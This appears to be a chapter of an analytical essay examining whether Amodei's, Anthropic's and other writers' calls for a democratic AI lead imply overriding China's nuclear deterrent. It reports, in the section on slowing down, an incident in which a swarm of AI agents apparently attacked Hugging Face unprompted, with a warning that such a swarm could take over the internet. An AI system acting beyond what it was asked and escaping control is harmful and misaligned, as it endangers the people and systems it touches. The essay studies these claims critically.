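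At the end of the process, the adversaries "give up competing with democracies", but Amodei doesn't say what they would have to stop doing. If they only had to give up trying to dominate other countries, a Chinese government could agree and keep its political system and its missiles. If they had to give up building powerful AI, they would depend on the coalition's goodwill for their security. Nuclear weapons would then be their best remaining guarantee, and they would want to keep these weapons more than ever.

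### Three readings of "military superiority"

The plain meaning of Amodei's words suggests that he has conventional strength in mind. His stated purpose is also mostly defensive, since he wants democracies to be strong enough that autocracies can't conquer or sabotage them. A coalition with much better conventional forces could defend Taiwan and keep shipping lanes open despite China's second-strike capability.

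Amodei calls this superiority a stick and expects it to help persuade adversaries to stop competing, but conventional superiority is a weak stick against a nuclear power. It may deter China from starting a war over Taiwan, but China doesn't have to make concessions to avoid an invasion that nobody would dare to launch. The United States had far stronger conventional forces than China in the 1990s, and China kept competing.

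On the **nuclear override** reading, the coalition could disarm its rivals, which would make the "stick" of military superiority as strong as the plan seems to need. Amodei also wants democracies to "set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world, and he wants to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. This reading fits both aims, since a government with a working nuclear deterrent could resist them.

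But Amodei never says that the coalition would disarm anyone, and most of what he describes doesn't seem suited to that aim. The coalition wins over "more and more of the world" by sharing benefits, and its adversaries come round "eventually". A coalition that could disable China's missiles would have less need to wait. This suggests that Amodei was thinking of a slower kind of pressure, but it isn't conclusive, because Aschenbrenner expects nuclear deterrents to be overridden and still wants to offer China a settlement.

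The omission is harder to interpret. If Amodei expected AI to defeat nuclear deterrence, he left out the most dangerous part of his plan. But he says at the start of the essay that he wants to avoid a "sci-fi" tone, which he thinks makes people take claims about AI less seriously. He may have had views on nuclear weapons and decided that a hopeful essay was the wrong place for them.

Military superiority can be read as one part of a wider effort to isolate an adversary. The adversary can take the deal or stay outside the coalition, without the best medicine and technology, while most other countries join. Military superiority only has to stop it from seizing by force what it can't get by staying outside. Nearly every clause of Amodei's description fits this reading, including the isolation of the "worst adversaries" and the need for wise decisions about "the balance between carrot and stick".

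The methods Amodei describes after the entente passage also support this reading, since none of them involves destroying missiles. He hopes democracies will use their better AI to win an "information war" by countering propaganda and giving people in autocracies information that their governments can't block. He imagines everyone having an AI in their pocket with superhuman versions of the skills of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. He expects a "long and protracted fight" and a gradual shift towards democracy.

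Isolation works slowly, and the coalition's lead may not last long enough for it to succeed. If China develops its own powerful AI before it feels enough pressure to take the deal, it will no longer need the deal. China is also the largest trading partner of many of the countries the coalition would have to win over, so isolating it would be difficult and expensive for them too.

Isolation is still the best reading of the passage as a whole, with conventional strength as its military part. The only part of the plan that might imply override, on the scale set out earlier, is the promise that adversaries will give up competing so as not to "fight a superior foe". They might do so with their deterrent intact, but only if they wanted the carrot badly enough. Amodei doesn't say what the coalition would do about a nuclear-armed government that refused. It could accept the refusal and live with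 a permanent rival, or it could try to compel that government, which would require override.

### The comparison with 1991

Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies have the upper hand and Francis Fukuyama's dreams come true. Fukuyama, a political scientist, wrote about the "End of History" and the final triumph of liberal democracy. Aschenbrenner also refers to 1991, but he means the American-led victory over Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, whereas Amodei means the end of the Cold War, in which the losing side had tens of thousands of them.

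The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with its nuclear arsenal intact. Its missiles could still have destroyed the United States, but they couldn't repair the Soviet economy or keep the republics in the union. Democracies thus gained the upper hand over a nuclear power without disarming it. This supports the isolation reading, since the Soviet breakup would be an odd precedent to choose for override.

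The word "eternal" is the problem, because the advantage democracies held in 1991 didn't last. The Soviet government fell despite its nuclear arsenal, but Russia kept the weapons, recovered some of its strength and invaded Ukraine. Fear of nuclear war is one reason NATO countries have not sent their own armies to fight Russia, so the arsenal has given Moscow considerable freedom to use force against a neighbour. China became rich partly by trading with democracies, and Amodei writes that the world seems to be heading for a second Cold War.

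To make 1991 permanent, a coalition with a temporary lead would therefore have to prevent such a recovery. It might stay ahead for good because its AI keeps producing better AI. Its adversaries might accept the bargain before the lead ran out, or become democracies themselves. Amodei hopes for some mixture of these, and each is possible while China and Russia still have nuclear weapons. But he can't guarantee any of them, and a coalition about to lose its lead might be tempted to use its military superiority while it could.

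The Soviet leadership also let its empire go largely without a fight. A Chinese leadership might not be so restrained if it believed that foreign AI was helping its citizens to overthrow it. It would gain little by threatening nuclear war over this, but a government that fears for its survival is more likely to misread a cyberattack or a naval exercise. The risk of nuclear escalation would therefore be higher than in 1991.

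### A one-sided world, in essays and interviews of 2025

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones at lower cost. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that restrictions on chip exports had become more important, although some people concluded that they had failed. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and he thought building it would take millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000. A country can smuggle tens of thousands of chips, he wrote, but it is hard to hide purchases worth tens of billions of dollars.

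Amodei argued that if China obtained millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both China and the United States. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while. He thought the bipolar world might not stay balanced. Even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably devote more talent and money to military uses, and its industrial base could help it take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything".

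Amodei treats parity in AI as precarious, but he doesn't mention nuclear weapons, which are the obvious reason to doubt this. During the Cold War, neither superpower could use a lead in some class of weapons to control the other, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If deterrence still works this way, parity in AI is less dangerous than he suggests, and so is falling somewhat behind. China might gain markets, allies and perhaps Taiwan, but it couldn't dictate terms to Washington. If deterrence no longer works this way, he is right about parity, but he needed to explain why it would fail.

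The essay also describes how a temporary lead could become a lasting one. AI can help build smarter AI, so the side that first builds such AI might keep extending its lead. Amodei presents this as a possibility and says it is unclear whether a unipolar world would last. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had cautioned that AI's ability to improve itself would probably matter less than people imagine, because other factors would eventually limit what the extra intelligence could achieve. The two claims are compatible, since a coalition might stay ahead in AI indefinitely while its lead in weapons grew slowly or stopped growing.

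The lead was fairly small in early 2025. Amodei judged that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models that were seven to ten months older. At ten times the normal pace of progress, that gap would equal only six to eight years of technology, far less than the Gulf War gap. This is not his estimate of the lead the coalition would have, because he expected export controls to widen the gap in computing power.

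In another footnote, he writes that the goal of the controls is to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should be able to enjoy the benefits of AI. This makes the plan more humane, but it may weaken the 2024 bargain, in which countries received the benefits in exchange for supporting the coalition. If China gets the new medicines either way, it has less reason to stop competing, and the coalition has to rely more on military superiority. Amodei could reply that the offer is open to everyone on the same terms, but he doesn't say so.

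His interviews from the same months are no more specific about the military side. When ChinaTalk asked how AI would affect national power, he named controlling drone swarms and analyzing intelligence. Better analysis might help find mobile missile launchers, but he didn't say so. He also said it would be important "to achieve a balance of power" between 2026 and 2030, which sounds like a more modest goal than a commanding lead.

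He went further in early 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In its *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that whoever establishes dominance in AI "will have military and economic dominance everywhere". Taken literally, this implies override, because no country has military dominance over another that can still destroy its cities. It is the closest he came to override in these texts, but he said it in passing, in an answer about chip exports, and may have meant only that the leader would be stronger than everyone else.

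Later in the same conversation, he said that without AI for national security, "we are going to be defenseless against our adversaries". Taken just as literally, this implies override of the American arsenal, since a country with working nuclear weapons isn't defenceless. He mentioned nuclear weapons a moment later, but only to say that nobody wants AI to fire them without a human in the loop, which he called the plot of *Dr. Strangelove*. This was a limit on how the United States should use AI in its own forces. In 2026, Amodei took up the separate question of whether an enemy's AI could make those forces useless.

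## Anthropic's 2026 texts: doubt about the nuclear deterrent as a reason to lead

In January 2026, Dario Amodei took up the question he had left open in 2024. He wrote that democracies can't be sure their nuclear weapons would protect them from a country with powerful AI, and he gave this as a reason to keep China from getting ahead. He did not write that democracies should or could disarm China. But the same doubt may apply to China's arsenal, which raises the question of how much of Aschenbrenner's claim Amodei has accepted. He and Anthropic published three more texts on the subject by September and kept the demand for a lead in all of them, even when Amodei called for slower progress.

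### The passage on deterrence

Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Its third section is about governments and companies that might use AI to seize power. Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million AI "geniuses" appear somewhere in about 2027 and think ten times as fast as everyone else. He thinks that if one country's military controlled them all and no other country had anything comparable, a war would resemble one "between humans and mice". The geniuses could build and coordinate millions or billions of armed drones, perhaps "an unbeatable army". He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.

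An obvious objection is that a country with nuclear weapons can answer a drone invasion with a nuclear threat. Amodei replies: "I'm not totally sure we can be confident in the nuclear deterrent". He suggests that powerful AI could

- find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines,
- run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure, or
- launch a cyberattack on the satellites that detect nuclear launches.

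He doesn't explain how any of these would work, and a later chapter covers whether they could. They would also do very different amounts of damage. A country that lost its submarines would lose the weapons most likely to survive a first strike. A successful influence operation could stop anyone from carrying out a launch order. An attack on the satellites would do much less by itself. The government would lose the warning it needs to fire its silo-based missiles before enemy warheads reach them, but submarines at sea could still retaliate.

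Amodei's list fits the American arsenal better than the Chinese one. All American land-based ICBMs are in silos, where they depend on early warning, and the rest of the country's long-range missiles are on submarines. China also has road-mobile launchers, which Aschenbrenner named as a target but Amodei leaves out. Amodei seems to have considered how democracies could lose their deterrent without working out how anyone would attack China's.

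On this reference's scale, Amodei raises override of the nuclear deterrent as a possibility, a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's "it seems likely". "Maybe these things aren't feasible", he writes, and maybe the deterrent will still be effective, but the stakes seem too high to take the risk. He also warns at the start of the essay that nothing in it is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

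Amodei makes a stronger claim a few paragraphs earlier, in his discussion of surveillance. He writes that sufficiently powerful AI could "likely" compromise any computer system in the world, and adds in a footnote that other countries would be unable to defend themselves against whichever country had the most powerful AI. Nuclear command systems use computers, so if he meant "any" literally, he should think that the leader in AI could probably break into them. That goes well beyond not being totally sure that deterrence will hold. He doesn't make the connection, and he may have been thinking only of the phones and networks that a surveillance state would monitor.

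### Ways around an arsenal that still works

Amodei also thinks nuclear weapons might fail to protect a country even if they all work. An attacker with good enough surveillance and propaganda might take over gradually, so that there is never a clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. In a footnote, he adds that an attacker might call the defender's bluff. A drone swarm attack could fall between a conventional and a nuclear attack in severity, and he is unsure whether a democracy would respond with nuclear weapons, even at substantial risk of being conquered.

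The worry that a nuclear threat might be a bluff predates AI. During the Cold War, Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris, and France built its own nuclear weapons. The worry is most convincing for a place like Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons and would depend on another country's willingness to use them. It is less convincing for the United States itself, because a government about to lose the whole country would have little left to protect by holding back.

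The defender's missiles still work in both cases, so neither is nuclear override. A coalition following the entente strategy might get around China's deterrent in the same way. The "information war" that Amodei proposed in 2024 would include no single event that Beijing could believably answer with a nuclear threat. The coalition could therefore put pressure on China without disarming it, but only until Chinese leaders decided that their rule was at stake.

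In the same footnote, Amodei mentions that different assessments of the deterrent might change the game theory of nuclear conflict "in a destabilizing manner". He gives no example, but this could happen if Chinese leaders believed that AI had made American submarines vulnerable while American leaders believed the submarines were safe. China might then invade Taiwan, expecting the United States to back down, and the United States might issue a nuclear threat, expecting China to take it seriously. The danger comes from the disagreement, so it exists even if AI has not made the submarines vulnerable.

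### Why the doubt becomes a case for leading

In another footnote, Amodei says that nuclear-armed democracies should make their deterrents more secure, which is the most direct remedy if they may be vulnerable. But he doesn't want them to rely on these improvements, because nobody knows what powerful AI will be able to do or which defences, if any, will work against it.

A lead in AI could help with the hardening, since the country with the best AI can look for weaknesses in its own forces before a rival finds them. There is some evidence for this from ordinary software. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, reports that when the company gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in the web browser in one month than in all of 2025. Nuclear command software might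 benefit similarly. But if AI reveals that a submarine's noise or wake gives it away, the navy may need ten years and a new class of submarine to fix the problem.

If democracies only wanted to protect their deterrents, though, they would not need superiority in AI, and keeping up with China would be enough. Amodei says that defenders could counter AI-enabled weapons with their own drones and cyberdefences only if they had comparably powerful AI, so the outcome depends on the balance of power in AI. Maintaining that balance requires only parity.

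Amodei has two arguments for going further. The first, which he already made in 2025, is that AI helps to build better AI, and this feedback could let the leader pull away. Parity may then be unstable, and the only safe way to avoid falling behind is to be ahead. The second is that even a stable balance would leave the world divided into spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with several powers that can't defeat each other and whose people can't overthrow them. He considers this bad enough that AI-enabled autocracy has to be prevented even where it threatens nobody abroad.

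Amodei therefore wants democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. A coalition with "predominance in powerful AI" could defend itself and also "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses". Doubt about the nuclear deterrent is a reason to match autocracies and, together with the argument about feedback, to outclass them to some extent. Amodei's case against the Chinese government's surveillance of its own citizens doesn't depend on whether the American or Chinese arsenal is secure, though a fully secure Chinese arsenal would make it much harder for the coalition to act against that surveillance.

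### Whether the doubt extends to China's arsenal

Amodei writes that "we" can't be confident in the deterrent, where "we" means countries facing an AI power. If the entente strategy succeeds, China will be one of those countries. The coalition could use all three of his methods, and it would have a smaller arsenal to disarm than China would. His comparison with humans and mice also applies to any countries without equivalent AI. So anyone who accepts his doubt has to accept that a large democratic lead might put China's deterrent at risk.

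A good objection is that this turns a defensive worry into an offensive plan, and the probabilities make the objection stronger. If there is even a 10% chance that a country with a large lead in AI could disarm a nuclear rival, the rival should worry, because it could lose everything. The leading country should not attack even if the chance is 90%, because it could lose several cities if the attack failed. If governments take precautions whenever the chance is above 1% but would attack only if it were above 99%, then at nearly every probability it is reasonable to fear an attack but not to plan one. Amodei's "not totally sure" is compatible with any probability except one near zero, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument requires one near 100%.

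Some of what Amodei and Anthropic say elsewhere also supports a defensive reading. Amodei thinks certain offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons should count as crimes against humanity. Anthropic has refused to let its technology be used in fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million drone*, although this put it in conflict with the Pentagon. But the refusal has little bearing on nuclear forces, because software that finds submarines in sensor data isn't a weapon, and a navy could use it with a human approving every shot.

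Other passages are less defensive. Amodei wants to arm democracies with the tools "to defeat autocracies in the age of AI", and he wants their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* concludes that Amodei considers the tools he would ban at home legitimate when democracies use them against autocratic adversaries. That is a fair description of the direction in which he leans, though it goes slightly further than the essay, which sets out limits at home in some detail and says much less about limits abroad.

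By the test from the first chapter, these phrases don't imply override. A coalition can contain China while China keeps its full second-strike capability, as the United States contained the Soviet Union for four decades. It can also outclass China in conventional war and limit Chinese surveillance to some extent by withholding chips. Amodei also mentions "an even stronger version" of his position, in which autocracy is no longer a form of government people can accept. Acting on that version against a nuclear-armed government that wanted to stay in power might well require override, but he presents it only as a view one could hold.

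The defensive reading is therefore right, but it doesn't make the policy safe. To learn whether AI can find American submarines, the United States would have to build the best detector it can and test it on its own fleet. A detector that works would also find Chinese submarines. Chinese planners couldn't tell from the outside why the Americans built it, so they would have to plan for what the coalition could do with it. The coalition might be able to exploit that uncertainty without attacking, because a government that thinks its deterrent has a 20% chance of failing has a reason to make concessions it would otherwise refuse.

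China also has a reason to act early, as Aschenbrenner recognised. According to FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. Bauschard (2026) cites this warning in *The Race to What?*, an essay in his newsletter on education and AI. Chinese leaders could justify any of these actions with Amodei's sentence that the stakes are too high to take a risk. He uses it as though leading were the cautious choice, but a lead that frightens a nuclear power also carries a nuclear risk, which he would need to compare with the risk of not leading.

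One easy way for the coalition to make the distinction between defence and offence believable would be to promise not to use AI against China's nuclear forces, ideally in exchange for a matching promise from China. Such a promise would be hard to verify, but it would publicly commit the coalition to a defensive strategy. Amodei doesn't propose one where he discusses deterrence, and neither Anthropic's May paper nor the geopolitical part of his June essay includes one.

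### Three later texts, graded by their wording

Anthropic's paper appeared in May and Amodei's "Policy on the AI Exponential" in June. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI. The table applies the scale from the first chapter to these three texts and includes the January essay for comparison.

| | Main wording | China's arsenal | Democracies' arsenals |
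|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January | Democracies should "match and outclass" autocracies; the deterrent may fail | Absent, though the possibility follows from his doubt | Override raised as a possibility |
| Anthropic, May | A lead of 12 to 24 months is "a powerful deterrent to aggression" | Absent | Absent |
| Amodei, June | Marines against medieval swordsmen; "contain and outcompete" | Implied by the comparison, absent from the goals | Implied by the comparison |
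| Amodei, September | Slow down without giving up the American lead | Absent from the three-step plan | Implied by a sentence on Chinese military domination |

The May paper is the most modest of the four. Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, tighter export controls and a crackdown on copying American models have left China 12 to 24 months behind the United States, and the gap is still growing. In the bad one, Chinese companies are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects the lead to come from computing power. It cites one estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, and another that Huawei will produce 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026.

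Anthropic mentions nuclear weapons only when it discusses people who might misuse AI to build them. It says that democracies need a lead to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, and that the lead would give the United States leverage over China on trade, AI governance and strategic competition. Democracies could get these terms and this leverage even if China kept all its missiles. They could also deter aggression, for example by having a much better air force.

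The best evidence that Anthropic isn't counting on override here is its objection to the word "race". Anthropic says the word suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, whereas it expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". Override would be such a finish line, because once the coalition could destroy China's arsenal without suffering retaliation, the contest would be over, or at least the coalition could end it. Aschenbrenner expects the coalition to gain that ability, which is hard to reconcile with the May paper.

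Anthropic's bad scenario is also milder than the one in January. China has better cyberweapons, access to American infrastructure and a growing share of the AI market in poorer countries, and the balance of power is shifting in its favour, but no country conquers another. This may be because China is still slightly behind in this scenario, but it also means that Anthropic made its whole case for a lead without relying on the failure of deterrence. In the paper, Anthropic expects a government to put a new AI capability into military use "in weeks, not years", but doesn't consider what this would mean for nuclear forces.

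Mint's opinion column *Anthropic vs. China*, which discusses the paper, did bring up nuclear deterrence. The columnist says that mutual assured destruction held off nuclear war "passably well" for 70 years and that a cyberattack could shut down China's economy as easily as America's. On this view, rough parity in AI might be stable for the same reason the Cold War was. Anthropic calls a neck-and-neck race "destabilizing", mainly because companies would cut corners on safety and governments would hesitate to regulate them. The two claims are compatible, since parity could keep the peace between states while making an AI accident more likely.

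In June, Amodei returned to stronger language, writing that AI "resets the whole game board" and comparing it to nuclear weapons, "but potentially even more so". He imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses that assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. He writes that if this country faced one without powerful AI, or one just three years behind, it could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

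The comparison fails if the swordsmen keep their full second-strike capability, because swordsmen who could destroy Los Angeles would not be in a hopeless position. So the sentence implies, with the hedge "could", that AI would override the nuclear deterrent of any nation that falls behind, including China. The comparison does not seem limited to armies in the field, since he begins the sentence with nations and has just said that AI will probably be the dominant source of a nation's military power.

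The comparison shouldn't be taken literally, though, because its numbers don't fit what Amodei has said before. The Middle Ages ended roughly 450 years before the Second World War, so opening a gap that large in three years would take about 150 years of progress each year. In 2024 he was "very skeptical" that even one century of progress could fit into a year, at least in biology. At ten times the normal pace, a three-year lead would equal 30 years of progress, which is the gap between the Marines of 1944 and the soldiers of 1914, who had machine guns and artillery. Technology moved slowly for much of those 450 years, so the calculation is rough, but the comparison is best read as a vivid way to say "overwhelming". A later chapter discusses how large a lead would be overwhelming against a nuclear power.

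Amodei's goals in June are close to those of 2024. He wants a coalition that ideally grows to include the whole world, and its members have to reject AI-powered repression. A Chinese government could meet that condition and keep its missiles, though it would have to give up some of the methods it uses to stay in power. If it refused, the coalition would be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" it, and China could still keep its deterrent.

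He also says that, to defend each other, the members need enough cyberdefences, drones, factories, classified computing power, weapons research and shared intelligence. He doesn't mention protecting their nuclear forces, though five months earlier he had said that nuclear-armed democracies should do so. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei says that AI will change policy as nuclear weapons changed geopolitics, and that governments may one day have to regulate the most powerful systems more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than like aeroplanes. He uses both comparisons to convey how important or dangerous AI is, and doesn't return to the question he raised in January of what AI might do to existing nuclear weapons.

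### What the call to slow down changes

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. In his September essay, he appeared to reverse this position, writing that "We must slow the pace". He gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it increasingly helped to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

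Amodei proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, allowing for how hard it is to verify that they comply.

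The demand for a lead survives all three. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Bauschard explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, since otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) describes the same constraint. In January, Amodei had repeated his 2025 view that withholding chips from China would give democracies a lead, and that they could give up part of it to work on safety. By September, he wanted them to start doing so.

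Amodei's language about China has also become firmer. In a passage quoted by Bauschard, he says that if projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party took the lead and avoided losing control of their AI, they "will be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. In January he answered one reason to doubt that drones could do this, the nuclear deterrent, with a "maybe", but here he doesn't hedge. He may now assume that China could override the American arsenal, or that the United States wouldn't use it against drones, as he suggested in his footnote about a bluff. He may also have had smaller democracies in mind.

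Bauschard calls the argument "an incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating for a conclusion whose intermediate steps are missing. He asks how an advantage in the best models would produce military domination when drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. The argument also lacks an explanation of how that advantage would overcome a nuclear deterrent, which the January essay at least attempted to provide.

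Slowing down may make a larger lead more necessary. In May, Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In September, Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. If the lead is eight months and American companies slow down by a year, China ends up four months ahead. With an 18-month lead, they could slow down by a year and stay ahead, but only by six months when it mattered most, which is close to Anthropic's bad scenario. To have the extra year and a comfortable margin, democracies would need a lead of two years or more. That gives Amodei a further reason to want strict chip controls.

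The third step could relax this constraint, because democracies wouldn't have to use up their lead if China slowed down too. Amodei now wants governments to attempt international cooperation on AI, which is a change from January, when he described himself as generally a sceptic about it, with a possible exception for biological weapons. But if both sides slow down equally, the gap between them stays the same. China would have to agree to remain second, and to accept the same doubt about its nuclear deterrent that Amodei thinks democracies can't safely accept about theirs.

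The first reactions were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". To get China to agree, democracies would probably have to let it narrow the gap or offer it some assurance about its nuclear forces. In outlining the third step, Amodei mentions only the difficulty of verifying compliance.

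## What other AI companies and national-security writers say

Between July 2024 and January 2025, Sam Altman, Cullen O'Keefe, Alexandr Wang and a commission that advises the US Congress all urged the United States to lead in AI. Unlike Aschenbrenner, they didn't promise in these appeals that the lead would let the country disarm a nuclear power. Most of the researchers who examined that possibility, many of them writing for the RAND Corporation, didn't recommend a race.

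In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a "dominance doctrine", the view that whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to neutralise all opponents cheaply and at little risk. They cite Aschenbrenner, Amodei, RAND and *Superintelligence Strategy*, but the passages they quote about defeating nuclear weapons are all Aschenbrenner's. They add that some people in this camp would use a lead for diplomatic pressure rather than a disabling strike.

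The difference matters because it determines how much a lead in AI is worth. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the survival of nuclear deterrence will "fundamentally shape both the risks and the stakes of the AI competition".

### A lead for writing the rules

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *Who Will Control the Future of AI?* in the Washington Post a month after *Situational Awareness* came out. He wrote that either the United States and its allies build AI that spreads the technology's benefits, or authoritarian countries use it to "cement and expand their power", and that "there is no third option" (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*).

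In the passages quoted in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), Altman said authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would force companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build "next-generation cyberweapons to use against other countries". These harms are serious but fall far short of conquest. His remedies were also non-military. He wanted AI companies to protect their models from theft, and he wanted more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions.

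Nuclear technology comes up in those passages only as a model for governing AI. Altman suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. He used the same model two years later when he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and give countries and companies that follow its rules access to AI. Reporting on that proposal, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the IAEA operated even while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. Altman's preferred model has therefore always existed alongside nuclear deterrence.

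Altman's argument in his 2024 article doesn't depend on nuclear override, because it makes sense even if every country keeps its deterrent. The article does quote Vladimir Putin's statement that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world". Taken literally, this implies override, since nobody could rule a world in which a rival can still destroy their cities. But Altman used the quotation as evidence of what authoritarian leaders want, and he didn't say that Putin was right. He also warned about stolen user data, which would be an odd concern if he believed the winner would rule the world.

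Cullen O'Keefe published a more detailed plan, *Chips for Peace*, in the same month (O'Keefe, 2024). It proposes an agreement whose members would regulate their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep nonmembers from developing high-risk systems. He calls the last commitment nonproliferation, referring to AI rather than nuclear weapons. He took the plan's name from Atoms for Peace, as Amodei did for his own offer three months later, but Amodei, unlike O'Keefe, combined the offer with "robust military superiority."

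O'Keefe's plan relies on chips instead. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, he writes, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to the hardware and software for advanced AI, but it would keep its armed forces, including any nuclear weapons. O'Keefe compares AI chips to highly enriched uranium because controlling either gives leverage over what others can build. He warns that the comparison is imperfect, since chips have far more harmless uses.

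He also leaves open whether only democracies could join. China had shown some willingness to cooperate on catastrophic risks, and he thinks most countries that accept the conditions should be able to join. China could then be a full member while keeping its political system and its missiles. Amodei, by contrast, wants adversaries to eventually give up competing with democracies.

If China stayed out, the plan could still create a nuclear problem. Successful export controls would leave the members with advanced AI and China without it, the situation that made Amodei doubt the deterrent in January 2026. O'Keefe wants the gap for the sake of safety rules, but Chinese planners couldn't count on that. The plan would be safest if China joined early. It also depends heavily on factories in Taiwan, which are well within range of Chinese missiles, so even a strategy based on chips needs a way to deal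 with China's military power.

### Calls to win

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, went further in November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human capabilities in all cognitive domains.

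Altman and O'Keefe wanted the United States to use and keep a lead it already had. The Commission asked Congress to fund a race, but its recommendation describes what the project should build, not what the country should do with it afterwards. The United States could meet the goal of acquiring AGI before China while China kept its full second-strike capability, so the recommendation does not include overriding China's nuclear deterrent. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a journalist criticises the recommendation as a demand for a militarised race "based on threadbare evidence".

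The comparison with the Manhattan Project may suggest that AGI would be decisive in the way the atomic bomb was in 1945, but the bomb's history gives mixed support to that idea. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, until the first Soviet test in 1949. That is twice the lead Aschenbrenner thinks would bring complete dominance. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

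Sole possession of the atomic bomb did not by itself give the United States lasting dominance. A supporter of the race could reply that the country had few bombs at first and chose not to attack, whereas superintelligence might give its owner many more ways to apply pressure. That may be true, but the United States would have had to threaten or start a war to stop the Soviet programme, and a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would leave a future president with a similar choice.

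The main thesis of *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, is that the "Free World" must win the AGI race and also avert the "existential risks that remain for any winner". The article argues that military professionals need to frame these risks differently from earlier strategic issues such as nuclear weapons.

In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). He was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI companies and works for the US Department of Defense.

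The accompanying letter, which Scale AI published on its website, doesn't mention nuclear weapons and reads much more like a request for funding and policy changes than a military strategy. Wang wrote that the United States and China were in "a new kind of technological arms race" and that China's government spent about ten times as much as the American government on putting AI to use. He asked for five things: different spending priorities, a review of regulations that affect the AI workforce, government data that AI systems can use, cheap energy, and safety tests that don't hold back innovation.

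Wang's complaint about spending suggests that his "war" has little to do with weapons. He wrote that leading technology companies put about 60% of their AI investment into computing power, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the government put roughly 90% into algorithms. If the government copied the companies, it would spend far more on data, which Scale AI would be well placed to supply. The United States could do this and "win" in Wang's sense without affecting China's missiles.

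Wang used similar language at a conference in Qatar a month later, describing AI as a geopolitical battleground on which the United States had to beat China, according to TRT World's *America's AI war* (2025). In March he co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", a lead that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would "upend the nuclear balance entirely". In his letter to Trump, Wang doesn't say which of these would count as winning the AI war.

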